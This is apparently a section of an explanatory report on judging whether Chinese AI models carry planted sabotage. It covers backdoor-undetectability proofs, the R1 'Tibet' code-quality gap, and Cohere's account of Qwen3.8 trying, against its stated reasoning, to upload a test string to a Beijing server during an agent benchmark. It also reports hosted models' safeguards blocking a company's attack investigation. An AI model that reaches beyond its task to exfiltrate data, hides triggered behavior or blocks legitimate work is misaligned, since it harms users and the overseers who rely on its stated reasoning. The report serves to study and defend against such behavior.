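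These proofs mean that no amount of prompting can certify that a model has no backdoor. They are much less relevant to R1's reported gap, which CrowdStrike found by including the word "Tibet" in prompts. A backdoor of the kind in the proofs would stay inactive until someone with the key used it, so an ordinary audit would not find a disparity. There is also no sign that DeepSeek obfuscated R1, and other companies have retrained it in the usual way.

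### The Qwen upload

A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it is to infer intent even from behavior that looks like spying. The Canadian company Cohere ran Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents on security analysts' work. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest account. Asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

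Cohere reports that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and that it cannot tell whether the cause was a remnant of training or a deliberate way to "call home". According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), the company says nobody outside the lab that trained the model can know. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* notes that Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments and competes with Qwen. Alibaba had not commented when these articles appeared.

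Other researchers soon offered an innocent explanation. To train a model to act as an agent, a developer puts it in thousands of simulated computers and rewards it for finishing tasks. If those simulations routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could learn to save files there by default, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. On this account, the model chose a server in Beijing only because Alibaba keeps its servers there. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company's models had also developed strange habits in training.

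Cohere got part of its evidence by steering the model. To find out what had set off the upload, the company gave the model the beginning of the command and sampled hundreds of completions. In 23 to 36 percent of them, the model tried to reach the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. That address appears in many ordinary scripts, so a model that completes commands from memory would often write it. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. The second increase partly reflects the first, because a command to download a file needs an address. Among completions that contained an address, the watchlist's share only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four.

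Critics objected that steering shows what the model can write, not how often it acts this way unprompted. Cohere replied that the first attempt happened without steering, and it published the raw traces and a script for reproducing the behavior. According to The Indian Express, one researcher who analyzed the traces found that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to collect users' data.

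Much of this evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Cohere reran the prompt and got a correct detection rule, but if the behavior occurs only once in 100,000 runs, a single normal run is almost certain whether or not someone planted it. The low rate doesn't rule out that Alibaba planted the behavior either, since a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week could produce up to 100 attempts in that time. The harmless test string is perhaps the best evidence for a habit left over from training, although a deliberate mechanism might also test the connection before sending anything valuable.

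Repeated runs without steering would help most. If the model uploads something once per 100,000 calls, an investigator would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing an upload. The test environment should contain realistic documents and fake access keys, and a dummy server should accept the uploads so that the investigator can see what the model sends next. A habit left over from training becomes more likely if the model sends only test strings, mostly in tasks that resemble agent training, while a deliberate mechanism becomes more likely if it repeatedly picks out confidential documents and sends them to the same working address.

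The same runs could show whether the behavior depends on an identity cue, which Cohere's case did not involve. If uploads were five times as common for an American bank as for a Chinese one, about 300,000 calls for each bank would probably reveal the difference. The investigator should run other companies' models too, to see whether they upload test files to their own developers' clouds.

### Acting without proof of intent

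A customer can act without knowing whether a behavior was planted. Zhang suggests treating an open model like any other program downloaded from the internet, and a company that blocks the model's network access stops both accidental and deliberate uploads. A customer can also compare how often models write flawed code without knowing why they do. Suppose model A writes flawed programs 21 percent of the time for an American agency and 15 percent for everyone else, while model B does so 25 percent of the time for everyone. The agency gets safer code from model A, even though only model A writes worse code for the agency than for others.

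Intent matters more when a customer fears something that hasn't appeared in any test, because someone who planted one behavior may have planted others. How much proof is needed then depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. It makes sense to act when

probability of sabotage > cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

If missing sabotage is 99 times as bad as imposing an unnecessary ban, the threshold for a ban is a 1 percent probability of sabotage. If making a false public accusation is nine times as bad as failing to make a true one, the threshold for accusing is 90 percent. Reaching 90 percent from a prior of 1 percent takes a combined likelihood ratio of 891. A government could therefore reasonably ban a model without having enough evidence to make a public accusation.

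Booz Allen concedes that it cannot prove intent, but it still wants the US government to block Chinese and other untrusted models by default from government work and critical infrastructure unless they are shown to be trustworthy. For private companies, it recommends restricting such models in sensitive work unless they have been independently tested, contracts control their use, and the company monitors them continuously.

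Booz Allen's main practical argument is that waiting would be expensive. The United States let the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE into its telephone networks, and replacing their equipment has cost billions of dollars and is still unfinished. Flawed code would be harder to remove than this equipment, because once it is part of a larger product, nobody may know which model wrote it. Booz Allen also argues that a ban would match China's own restrictions, because its internet regulator must approve every generative AI service in the country and has not approved any leading American model.

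The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and barred them from buying more. Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether such restrictions also cover models that run on their own computers.

The argument from symmetry is about fairness between states, and it would be equally strong if Chinese models wrote perfect code. One could also reply that the same test should apply to everyone. If an unexplained disparity is enough reason to distrust a model, the American models that refused or misinformed less educated foreigners would fail too. Anthropic's concealed check for users in China would give Beijing a similar argument for distrusting American software.

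Others would judge models by what they do. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticizes both Washington and Beijing for focusing on who may have AI models. It advises Britain not to copy tighter American restrictions, because a ban on Chinese open models would most hurt firms that cannot afford the largest American laboratories' fees. It cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80 percent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) warns that restrictions could harm American security by preventing companies and universities from testing Chinese models and using them in their own defense. It describes a company that tried to investigate an attack with hosted models, but the safeguards on the first ones it tried blocked the work.

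Some test results support judging models by their behavior. The security vendor F5 scores models on how well they resist manipulation through prompts. In July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 led with 93, while the Chinese models Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2 scored about 81 and 47. The gap between the two Chinese models was nearly three times the gap between Qwen3.5 and Claude. F5 concludes that a model's provider is not a reliable guide to this kind of security. In Booz Allen's own test, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the fewest vulnerabilities, but Booz Allen's proposed ban would exclude it.

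But behavioral tests can miss a trigger that nobody thought to try, so a model's origin is also relevant. It indicates who could have ordered sabotage and what they would gain. In the terms of the worked example, origin belongs in the prior and behavior in the likelihood ratio. A government that bans all Chinese models is acting on the prior and the stakes, which may be reasonable for a weapons system but excessive for a restaurant's website. The government should state those reasons openly rather than cite a disparity of a few points.

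### A template for reporting a finding

A finding about intent should separate what the investigator measured from what they inferred, and name the exact weights, numerical precision and system prompt. It should avoid the phrase "consistent with sabotage", which is true of almost every disparity. The right-hand column applies the template to R1 and customers in Tibet.

| Part of the finding | What to state | R1 and customers in Tibet |
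|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Outcome, cue, matched control, sample size and uncertainty | 27.2 percent of programs flawed, against 22.8 percent with no place named; probably 250 programs each, from two publications; p about 0.26 |
| Explanations excluded | Each one, with the test that excluded it | A filter in DeepSeek's app, because CrowdStrike ran the published weights |
| Explanations left | All others, including those nobody has tested | Chance or scoring error, response to context, pretraining association, spillover, outside poisoning, covert trigger |
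| Confidence | Separate levels for whether the gap is real, what caused it and who was responsible; likelihood ratio and prior stated separately | Low that the gap is real; no basis for naming a cause or a culprit; probability of a covert trigger hardly different from the reader's prior |
| What would change it | Results that would raise or lower the probability of planting | Higher: one distinctive flaw that recurs only for Tibet, or an instruction in the training records. Lower: an equal gap for Nepal, or no gap in a test with about 1,520 programs per side |

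Any decision to ban, restrict or keep using the model belongs in a separate document that states the drawbacks weighed and the threshold used. If a later test shows that the gap was a scoring error, officials can see at once whether the decision depended on that gap.
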